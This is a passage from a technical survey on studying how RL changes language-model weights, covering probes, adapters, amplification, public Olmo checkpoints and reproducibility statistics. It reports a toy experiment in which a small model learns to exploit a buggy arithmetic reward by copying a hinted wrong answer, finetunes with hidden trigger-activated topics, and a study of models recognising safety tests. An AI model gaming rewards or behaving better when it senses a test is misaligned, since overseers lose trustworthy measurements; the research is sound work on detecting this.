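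The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, but the model chooses its move later, at the answer position. RL could have built a new way of choosing moves that operates between those two positions, and the probes would have missed it. Repeating the replacement at each checkpoint would show when layer 25 began to control the move. Because the original model rarely chooses well, the test should measure how much the two moves' scores change as well as which move the model chooses.

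Du and colleagues also built their dictionary from activations at the end of the prompt, which may have favoured features for how an answer starts and is laid out. Meng and colleagues found that RL's largest effects on next-token probabilities are concentrated at a small share of positions within the answer, so a new computation would be most likely to appear there.

### Existing or new?

For short RL runs on small models, the evidence suggests that RL uses computations the base model already has rather than creating new ones. Steering reproduced most of a run's measured gain, and the base model could already solve the problems on which RL improved its performance. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, similarly found that the largest gains came from selecting among strategies the model had learned in pretraining, and that no new reasoning patterns emerged.

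One reason to expect this is that RL can only reinforce answers the model writes. The R1-Zero run generated about 5.3 million answers, so a method with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each would have come up only about five times.

RL can still reach rare methods in stages. Suppose a method needs two steps, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so that both appear together once in a million answers. If the first step sometimes earns a reward by itself, RL may raise its probability to 50%, and the full method then appears once in 2,000 answers. This could help explain why prolonged training led to ProRL's results when shorter runs produced nothing new, although the internal studies described here didn't examine such a long run.

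The disagreement is also partly about what counts as new. A model that learns to carry out familiar steps in an unfamiliar order has a new procedure but no new features. An autoencoder would therefore show reuse of existing features, even if a test of whole solutions might show a new ability.

A more direct test would be to find a circuit that causes a correct step in the RL model, then give the base model the same partial solution and check whether that circuit produces the same step. If it does, RL probably taught the model to reach that point in a solution more often. If it doesn't, researchers could repeat the test on intermediate checkpoints to find when the circuit began to work.

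### Describing a weight difference in words

The methods so far require researchers to choose which behaviour or property to look for. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter that makes a finetuned model describe how finetuning changed it.

They first made thousands of finetuned copies of one model, each with a known change. In the main experiment, each copy had a hidden topic, such as basketball, which it brought up only when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter $A$ that could be added to any of the copies. For copy $M_i$ and its correct description $y_i$, training minimised

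$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log P_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid \text{"What topic have you been trained on?"}).$$

The adapter was trained on 4,660 copies and tested on 100 others. A language model scored how closely each description matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for the finetuned model's own answers when asked directly. The adapter also scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, even though no training example had used an invisible character. In a second experiment, another adapter scored 4.22 at recovering the headline behind a set of news stories.

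The adapters failed on kinds of change they had not been trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on models trained on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on models with hidden topics. The method also failed to find the secret codes. For each of five models, an adapter trained to report the code got none of 100 right. Goel and colleagues suggest that producing a behaviour may be easier than working backwards to the input that triggers it.

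The method was tested on synthetic finetunes, not RL. Most of the weight differences were low-rank LoRA updates, and for Qwen3-4B the scores dropped when finetuning had changed all the weights. Applying the method to RL would probably require thousands of RL runs with known effects, and a typical RL run has no single topic for the method to identify. It is unclear whether the adapter responds to the weight change itself or to the activations that result from it.

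### Amplifying a weight difference

Another approach is to exaggerate the change until its effects are easy to notice. The amplified model has weights

$$W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W,\qquad \alpha>1.$$

Researchers use the same formula to extrapolate training, but here the aim is to find out what the model has learned. Suppose RL raised the probability of a certain trick from 0.01% to 0.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 10. If the scores keep changing in proportion to $\alpha$, then $\alpha = 3$ multiplies the original odds by about 1,000 and raises the probability to roughly 9%. A tester would see the trick about once in every eleven answers from the amplified model, compared with once in every thousand from the RL model.

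Amplification also magnifies the random part of the weight change, and accuracy can collapse, as it does when researchers extrapolate training too far. Strange behaviour at a high $\alpha$ may therefore come from damage to the model rather than from RL training. To check, researchers can amplify a second run trained with a different reward and look for behaviour that appears in only one of the two. They can also check whether the behaviour occurs, even rarely, in the original RL model.

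### A small case of reward hacking

A small, informal experiment shows the uses and limits of studying activations when a model learns to cheat. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to solve arithmetic problems such as 25 − 12 − 18, using a reward program with a deliberate bug. The program accepted both the correct answer and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

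At first the model never found the bug, so RL had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, included an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero. Checkpoints saved every 100 steps would have shown the model before and after this change, but not during it.

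A probe on the activations told copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The probe also gave little warning before the model wrote anything. At the last token of the prompt, its AUC was only 0.565, close to guessing.

In a second version, the program required at least four lines of working. The model solved the sums instead of copying the hint, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experimenter had expected it to write plausible steps and then copy the hint, which would have been harder to spot. But its answers already often contained real working and almost never contained faked working that ended in the hint.

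This was one small model on a toy task, with a single run of each version. The experiment also trained the probe on labelled answers from the fully trained model, so it didn't test whether a probe could catch hacking as it began. To test that, the experimenter could save a checkpoint at every step around the change and apply the probe to the earlier ones. Probes are more likely to be useful where no program can check the answer, as with the learned reward models that DeepSeek found its models could exploit.

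## Which RL checkpoints are public, and how should they be compared?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published several series of RL checkpoints, each saved at many steps of a single training run. Other developers mostly publish a finished model, sometimes with the model from before RL. Researchers can compute the net weight change from the models before and after RL, but they need the intermediate checkpoints to see how the weights changed during training.

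### Public series

Ai2 keeps its models on Hugging Face, with each checkpoint on a separate branch of the model's repository. The branches for *Olmo 3 7B Think* have names of the form `step_XXXX`, and researchers can load any of them by name.

| Series | Size | Model before RL | RL method | Known RL checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, mathematics | 7B | Olmo 3 base | GRPO variant | at least 7, from step 100 to 1,900, and the final model |
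| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, other domains and a mixture | 7B | Olmo 3 base | GRPO variant | one series each |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B | its DPO checkpoint | GRPO variant | at least 18, from step 25 to 1,375, and the final model |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32B | Olmo 3 32B Think DPO | GRPO variant | at least 6, from step 100 to 2,300 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B | its DPO checkpoint | GRPO variant | a series that includes step 300 |
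| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | its DPO checkpoint | RLVR | 13, every 200 steps from 200 to 2,600 |
| EvolLM | 1B and 4B | – | PPO | one series per size |

Several of the Olmo 3 counts are minimums because they come from studies that used only some of the steps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces how reasoning models came to use the word "wait", covers the mathematics RL-Zero series and both Think series. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 13 intermediate steps of the 7B Think series. Together, the studies used 18 different steps of that series, all multiples of 25. This suggests that Ai2 saved the model every 25 steps, which would give 55 checkpoints.

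The evidence for Olmo 3 Instruct is second-hand. Tuwhy explains how to load step 300 of Ai2's original model on the page for a finetuned version, *Olmo 3 7B Instruct OPSA*. The OLMo 2 entry comes from Shiromani, and the EvolLM entry comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that the share of unchanged weights fell during training while accuracy went up and down.

RL-Zero is especially useful for research because every model starts from the base model. Most train on one kind of problem, such as mathematics or programming, and one trains on a mixture. Ai2's Hugging Face collection *olmo 3 post training* includes the datasets and the intermediate checkpoints for each domain. Ettinger and colleagues also published the hyperparameters for all their RL runs.

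Sources conflict on whether the training logs are available. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, says in the blog post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025) that the models come with training logs, but the page for Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math* still lists them as "coming soon". The page also names the programming dataset in one place and the mathematics dataset in another, so researchers would need to confirm which data the run used.

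The 3.0 and 3.1 versions of RL-Zero are separate series of checkpoints. For version 3.1, Ettinger and colleagues made small corrections to the loss and raised the maximum answer length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, among other changes. The final RL-Zero mathematics model is hard to place within its series because it comes from some step after 1,900, and *Inherited, Not Invented* found no record of which one.

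### Releases with only stage endpoints

Tülu 3 8B has public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RL, so subtracting the DPO weights from the RL weights gives the net change RL made to the weights.

Finished models with a common ancestor can still be useful for comparing methods. *Inherited, Not Invented* compares four models descended from Qwen2.5-32B: Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which used distillation instead of RL. QwQ-32B's developers started RL from what they call a "cold-start checkpoint", not from the base model, so subtracting Qwen2.5-32B's weights from QwQ-32B's would combine the effects of RL and the preparation for it.

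OpenAI has not released a base model for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, so researchers cannot subtract the base weights to see what finetuning changed. Some smaller community releases include checkpoints but no licence or step numbers, which limits how researchers can use them.

### Starting RL from pretraining checkpoints

Researchers can also make their own series of RL checkpoints, starting from different points in pretraining. The repository for Ai2's base model *Olmo 3 1025 7B* has checkpoints from the main pretraining stage and from both shorter stages that follow it. Researchers could run the same RL recipe from an early and a late checkpoint and test whether RL changes the weights more in the less trained model.

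Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in pretraining RL can work. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. For the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, RL on school mathematics raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL.

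On the harder MATH benchmark, RL alone stayed behind SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap. A model with four billion weights started with higher accuracy but gained no more from RL than the smaller model.

RL from the earliest checkpoints was unreliable. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint that differed only in random seed had almost identical training rewards, but one improved substantially on GSM8K and the other hardly improved. The failed run's reward on held-out problems reached only 10%, what a model would get for correct formatting alone. Bansal and colleagues report the successful seeds in their main results, so those results show what RL can achieve from an early checkpoint but don't measure how often it succeeds.

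The experiments also bear on whether RL creates new abilities. Applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, RL raised single-attempt accuracy and the chance of getting at least one of 32 attempts right. After SFT, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered the chance of getting any of 32 attempts right. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing often attributed to RL arises only when RL follows SFT. However, 32 attempts are too few to show that an ability is new, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would usually fail all 32.

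*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used a larger set of public starting checkpoints, applying RL with random rewards to 25 pretraining and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Random rewards would also make a good control for studies of weight changes. If a run with random rewards moves the weights as far as one with real rewards, most of the distance probably comes from noise. However, accuracy can improve even with random rewards, so some of the weight change in such a run may be useful.

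### What the releases leave out

Public RL releases usually contain the bf16 weights without the fp32 master copy. Researchers therefore can't see changes too small to alter the stored bf16 value, or check whether a weight that seems to stop and start was actually moving steadily.

Releases also tend to leave out the optimizer's running averages, which a researcher would need to continue a run exactly from a saved step. Without them, Adam has to start its averages again, and its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the full learning rate. Normal steps are smaller. If the gradients are mostly noise and Adam uses its default setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ for averaging gradients, the typical step is

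$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23\,\eta.$$

The first step of the restarted run would therefore be more than four times as large as usual. Raising the learning rate gradually from zero makes this step smaller, but the new run still won't follow the original path.

Public releases also often omit the answers sampled during training and their rewards, which would show what training was reinforcing when a new behaviour appeared. Answers sampled later from the public checkpoints are only a partial substitute, because they are not the ones that produced the weight change.

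Repeated runs are rare too. Each open series in *Inherited, Not Invented* comes from a single training run, so the researchers could estimate the uncertainty from sampling answers but not the variation between runs. They also trained their own models, including GRPO runs from the Olmo 3 base with checkpoints every 10 steps up to step 100. They published the analysis code but not the weights.

The largest model in the table has 32 billion weights. Leading AI companies study snapshots of much more capable models, but rarely let outsiders do the same. For example, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured evaluation awareness in snapshots from an experimental RL run. The rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned that it may be taking a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run.

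This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The measure counts only awareness that the model puts into words, so the rate could rise if RL made the model's reasoning longer or more explicit, even if the model recognised tests no more often than before. Outside researchers can't look for the cause in the weights because the snapshots are private.

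Developers also use snapshots to make training decisions. According to Lambert, the Olmo team ran RL on base models for feedback while choosing data for Olmo 3's mid-training.

### The cost of saving a run

A bf16 weight takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB and 50 checkpoints take 700 GB. Checkpoints that can be used to resume training are larger because they store an fp32 master copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. Each of these takes four bytes per weight, so one checkpoint takes 84 GB and 50 take 4.2 TB.

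Storing only the bf16 weights that changed can make a series of checkpoints far smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky developed PULSESync, which uses this method to send updated weights from the machines that train a model to those that generate its answers. It records the new value and position of each weight whose bf16 value changed since the last version, storing each position as the gap from the previous one, and compresses the result. The receiving machine overwrites those weights to get an exact copy of the new bf16 model.

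For a 7B model, this reduced each update from 14 GB to about 140 MB. As a rough estimate, if 1% of the weights change, the 70 million new values take 140 MB at two bytes each. The gaps between the changed weights' positions average 100, so most fit in one byte and add about 70 MB. Compression then reduces the total from 210 MB to about 140 MB.

At that size, a researcher could keep every step of a 400-step run in

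$$14 + 400 \times 0.14 = 70 \text{ GB},$$

a tenth of the space that 50 full checkpoints need. To load step 300, however, the software has to apply 300 patches in order, and one damaged patch would spoil every later step. Adding a full checkpoint every 100 steps would limit the damage and cost another 56 GB.

The saving shrinks as checkpoints get further apart, because more weights change between them. At three bytes per changed weight before compression, a patch is smaller than a full copy only if fewer than two thirds of the weights have changed. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at least 98% of weights stay the same over up to eight steps, so a patch covering eight steps would take at most about 420 MB. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero programming run changed 47% of the stored weights from start to end, so a single patch for the whole run would take about 9.9 GB, or about 70% of the size of the full model.

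These patches can't reproduce the fp32 master copy, in which nearly every weight changes at every step. A practical compromise would be to save bf16 patches throughout training and the full training state at a few steps.

Saving the answers would take little storage. If each of the 400 steps uses 512 answers averaging 5,000 tokens, stored at four bytes per token, they would take up about 4 GB, less than a third of one checkpoint.

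### Choosing and subtracting the checkpoints

The first step in a sound comparison is to find the checkpoint from which RL actually started. A series provides a way to check this. Suppose the assumed starting model is a distance $D$ from the true one, and RL then moves the weights by $d_t$ at right angles to that gap. The measured distance at step $t$ is

$$\sqrt{D^2 + d_t^2}.$$

If $D$ is 15% of the weight norm and RL adds 0.1%, the combined displacement is about 15.0003%. A displacement that starts large and barely grows therefore suggests that it was measured from the wrong starting model. Measured from the right one, it should start near zero.

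The next step is to count the weights whose stored bf16 values differ at all, with no fixed tolerance. To compute the displacement, the software should convert the weights to fp32, then sum the squared differences in fp32 or higher precision. In bf16, a running total of equal terms stops growing after 256 terms because the next term is too small to change it.

Checkpoints from nearby steps need more care. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.000122 apart. Suppose the master weights move by 0.000003 between two saves and are spread evenly between bf16 numbers. About 2.5% of them will cross to a new stored value, and each of those will appear to move by 0.000122. The norm of the measured change will be

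$$\sqrt{\frac{0.000122}{0.000003}} \approx 6.4$$

times the norm of the true one. If most master weights are still close to their starting values, the error can go the other way and hide nearly all the movement. Rounding barely affected the displacement of a whole DPO stage, but it can badly distort comparisons between steps that are close together. Researchers should use wider gaps or test the method on a run of their own with fp32 weights.

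Comparisons of behaviour need equally consistent settings. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* gave every checkpoint the same 76 tasks and system prompt, and used one language model for scoring and a second to check the scores. It limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. Olmo 3's answers grew longer during RL, so this limit could cut off more answers from later checkpoints and make their behaviour appear to change. *Inherited, Not Invented* allowed up to 12,288 tokens for the same series.

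### Random directions and matched distances

To tell whether a weight change is unusual, researchers need to compare it with random changes of the same size applied to the same starting checkpoint. Shiromani used three such controls. The first spreads a random change evenly over the whole model, the second matches the norm of the real change in each matrix, and the third copies the real change but randomizes its signs. The RL stage of OLMo 2 1B had 563, 469 and 474 times the effect of these controls, so the choice of control made little difference in this case.

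Numerical error can badly distort this kind of measurement when the changes are very small. Shiromani found that KL divergence computed in fp32 stops falling at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per token, even if the true value is lower. In one of the small Qwen models, a random change of 0.001% of the weight norm should give a KL of about 10⁻⁸, so the computed value would overstate the effect about threefold. Shiromani avoids the problem by calculating the effect from derivatives, without changing the weights.

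The models' weights should also have moved equally far from their starting points, because leverage often falls during training. Leverage is the effect of a weight change relative to that of a random change of the same size. In Shiromani's repeat of the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, it fell from about 3,300 at a displacement of 0.00029 to between about 1,450 and 1,500 at the end. Comparing an early checkpoint from one run with a late one from another could therefore show a twofold difference in leverage even if both runs used the same recipe.

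Matching the distance also reveals real differences, such as the roughly fivefold gap in leverage between the published DPO recipe and a simpler one. To find the cause, Shiromani changed one component at a time. Replacing the published loss, which averages over answer length, lowered leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3. Replacing the data lowered it by a factor of 1.8, and shortening the maximum text length made almost no difference. The large batch of 128 examples also mattered, but only with the published loss.

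The public checkpoints may not allow SFT and RL to be compared at the same size of weight change. *Inherited, Not Invented* used SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think that begin at step 5,000 of about 43,000. SFT moved the weights by at least 15% of their norm in total, so even at a constant speed they would have moved about 1.7% by step 5,000, more than ten times as far as RL moves them. Scaling down the final SFT change doesn't help, because it keeps the direction of the finished run and therefore the same leverage. A researcher would need to rerun the start of SFT and save checkpoints more often.

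Matching checkpoints by KL divergence is better for studying the effects of an equal change in outputs, such as how much each model forgets. Researchers should measure KL on the same text for every model and say which text they used, because two models can differ greatly on mathematics but very little in ordinary conversation.

### Repeating the training

The last step is to compare the result with the variation between runs of the same recipe. Shiromani's repeats of the OLMo 2 DPO stage show that a public result can be reproducible. Two runs with the data in different orders ended within 1% of the released model's displacement and 4% of its leverage. Leverage was 1,447 and 1,504 in the repeats, compared with 1,452 in the released model.

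At first, the repeats differed from the public model on one measurement, the effect of the weight changes relative to copies with random signs. It was 1,118 and 1,157 for the repeats and 1,012 for the public model. After Shiromani rounded the repeats to bf16, the format of the public model, their figures fell to 1,018 and 1,040, so most of the difference came from how the weights were stored rather than from training.

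The runs match in displacement and leverage, but they may have changed the weights in different directions, so it would help to know the cosine similarity between the repeats. RL may also be harder to reproduce than DPO, because small differences between runs lead the model to write different answers and then train on them.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found that reruns can differ almost as much from each other as from the starting model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which features in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B tended to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is the fraction of pairs kept for either model that were kept for only one.

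| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the starting model | Runs further from the start than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

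SFT produced a change much larger than the variation between its reruns, but GRPO did not, even though it improved accuracy on the task. The GRPO runs varied in length, and one used a different reward, which may have increased the distance between them. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

Computing the same model's feature pairs on a different type of GPU changed the result by about as much as changing the random seed. In their first analysis, the number of DPO runs that fell outside the range of reruns rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. The trend disappeared when they used one type of GPU throughout, and they withdrew the claim.

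They also proved a limit on what a few reruns can establish. Suppose training has no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs, so that the starting model is statistically just like the $k$ trained ones. Any of the $k+1$ models is then equally likely to be the odd one out. If the starting model is further from every run than any two runs are from each other, the strongest guarantee is

$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

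With four runs this is 20%, no matter how large the measured effect is, and getting it down to 5% would take 19 runs. The assumption is also artificial, because all the runs start from the same model.

The same test would be even harder to pass with raw weights. If two reruns have changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of $c$, the distance between them is

$$\|\Delta W\|\sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

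If two reruns change the weights by equal amounts, they end up closer to each other than to the starting model only if the cosine $c$ between their changes is above 0.5. At a cosine of 0.1, they would be 1.34 times as far from each other as from the start, even though that cosine would be far above chance in a large matrix. For RL weights, it makes more sense to test whether the cosine exceeds its chance level.

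Comparing two methods directly takes fewer runs. If $n_1$ runs of one method and $n_2$ of another really come from the same distribution, the probability that their displacements fall into two separate ranges is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}.$$

If the training method made no difference, all four runs of either method would be further from the starting model than all four runs of the other 2.9% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, every SFT run was further from the starting model than every DPO run at 29 steps. A similar study of weight changes could compare four RL runs with four SFT runs from one public checkpoint, using the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps.
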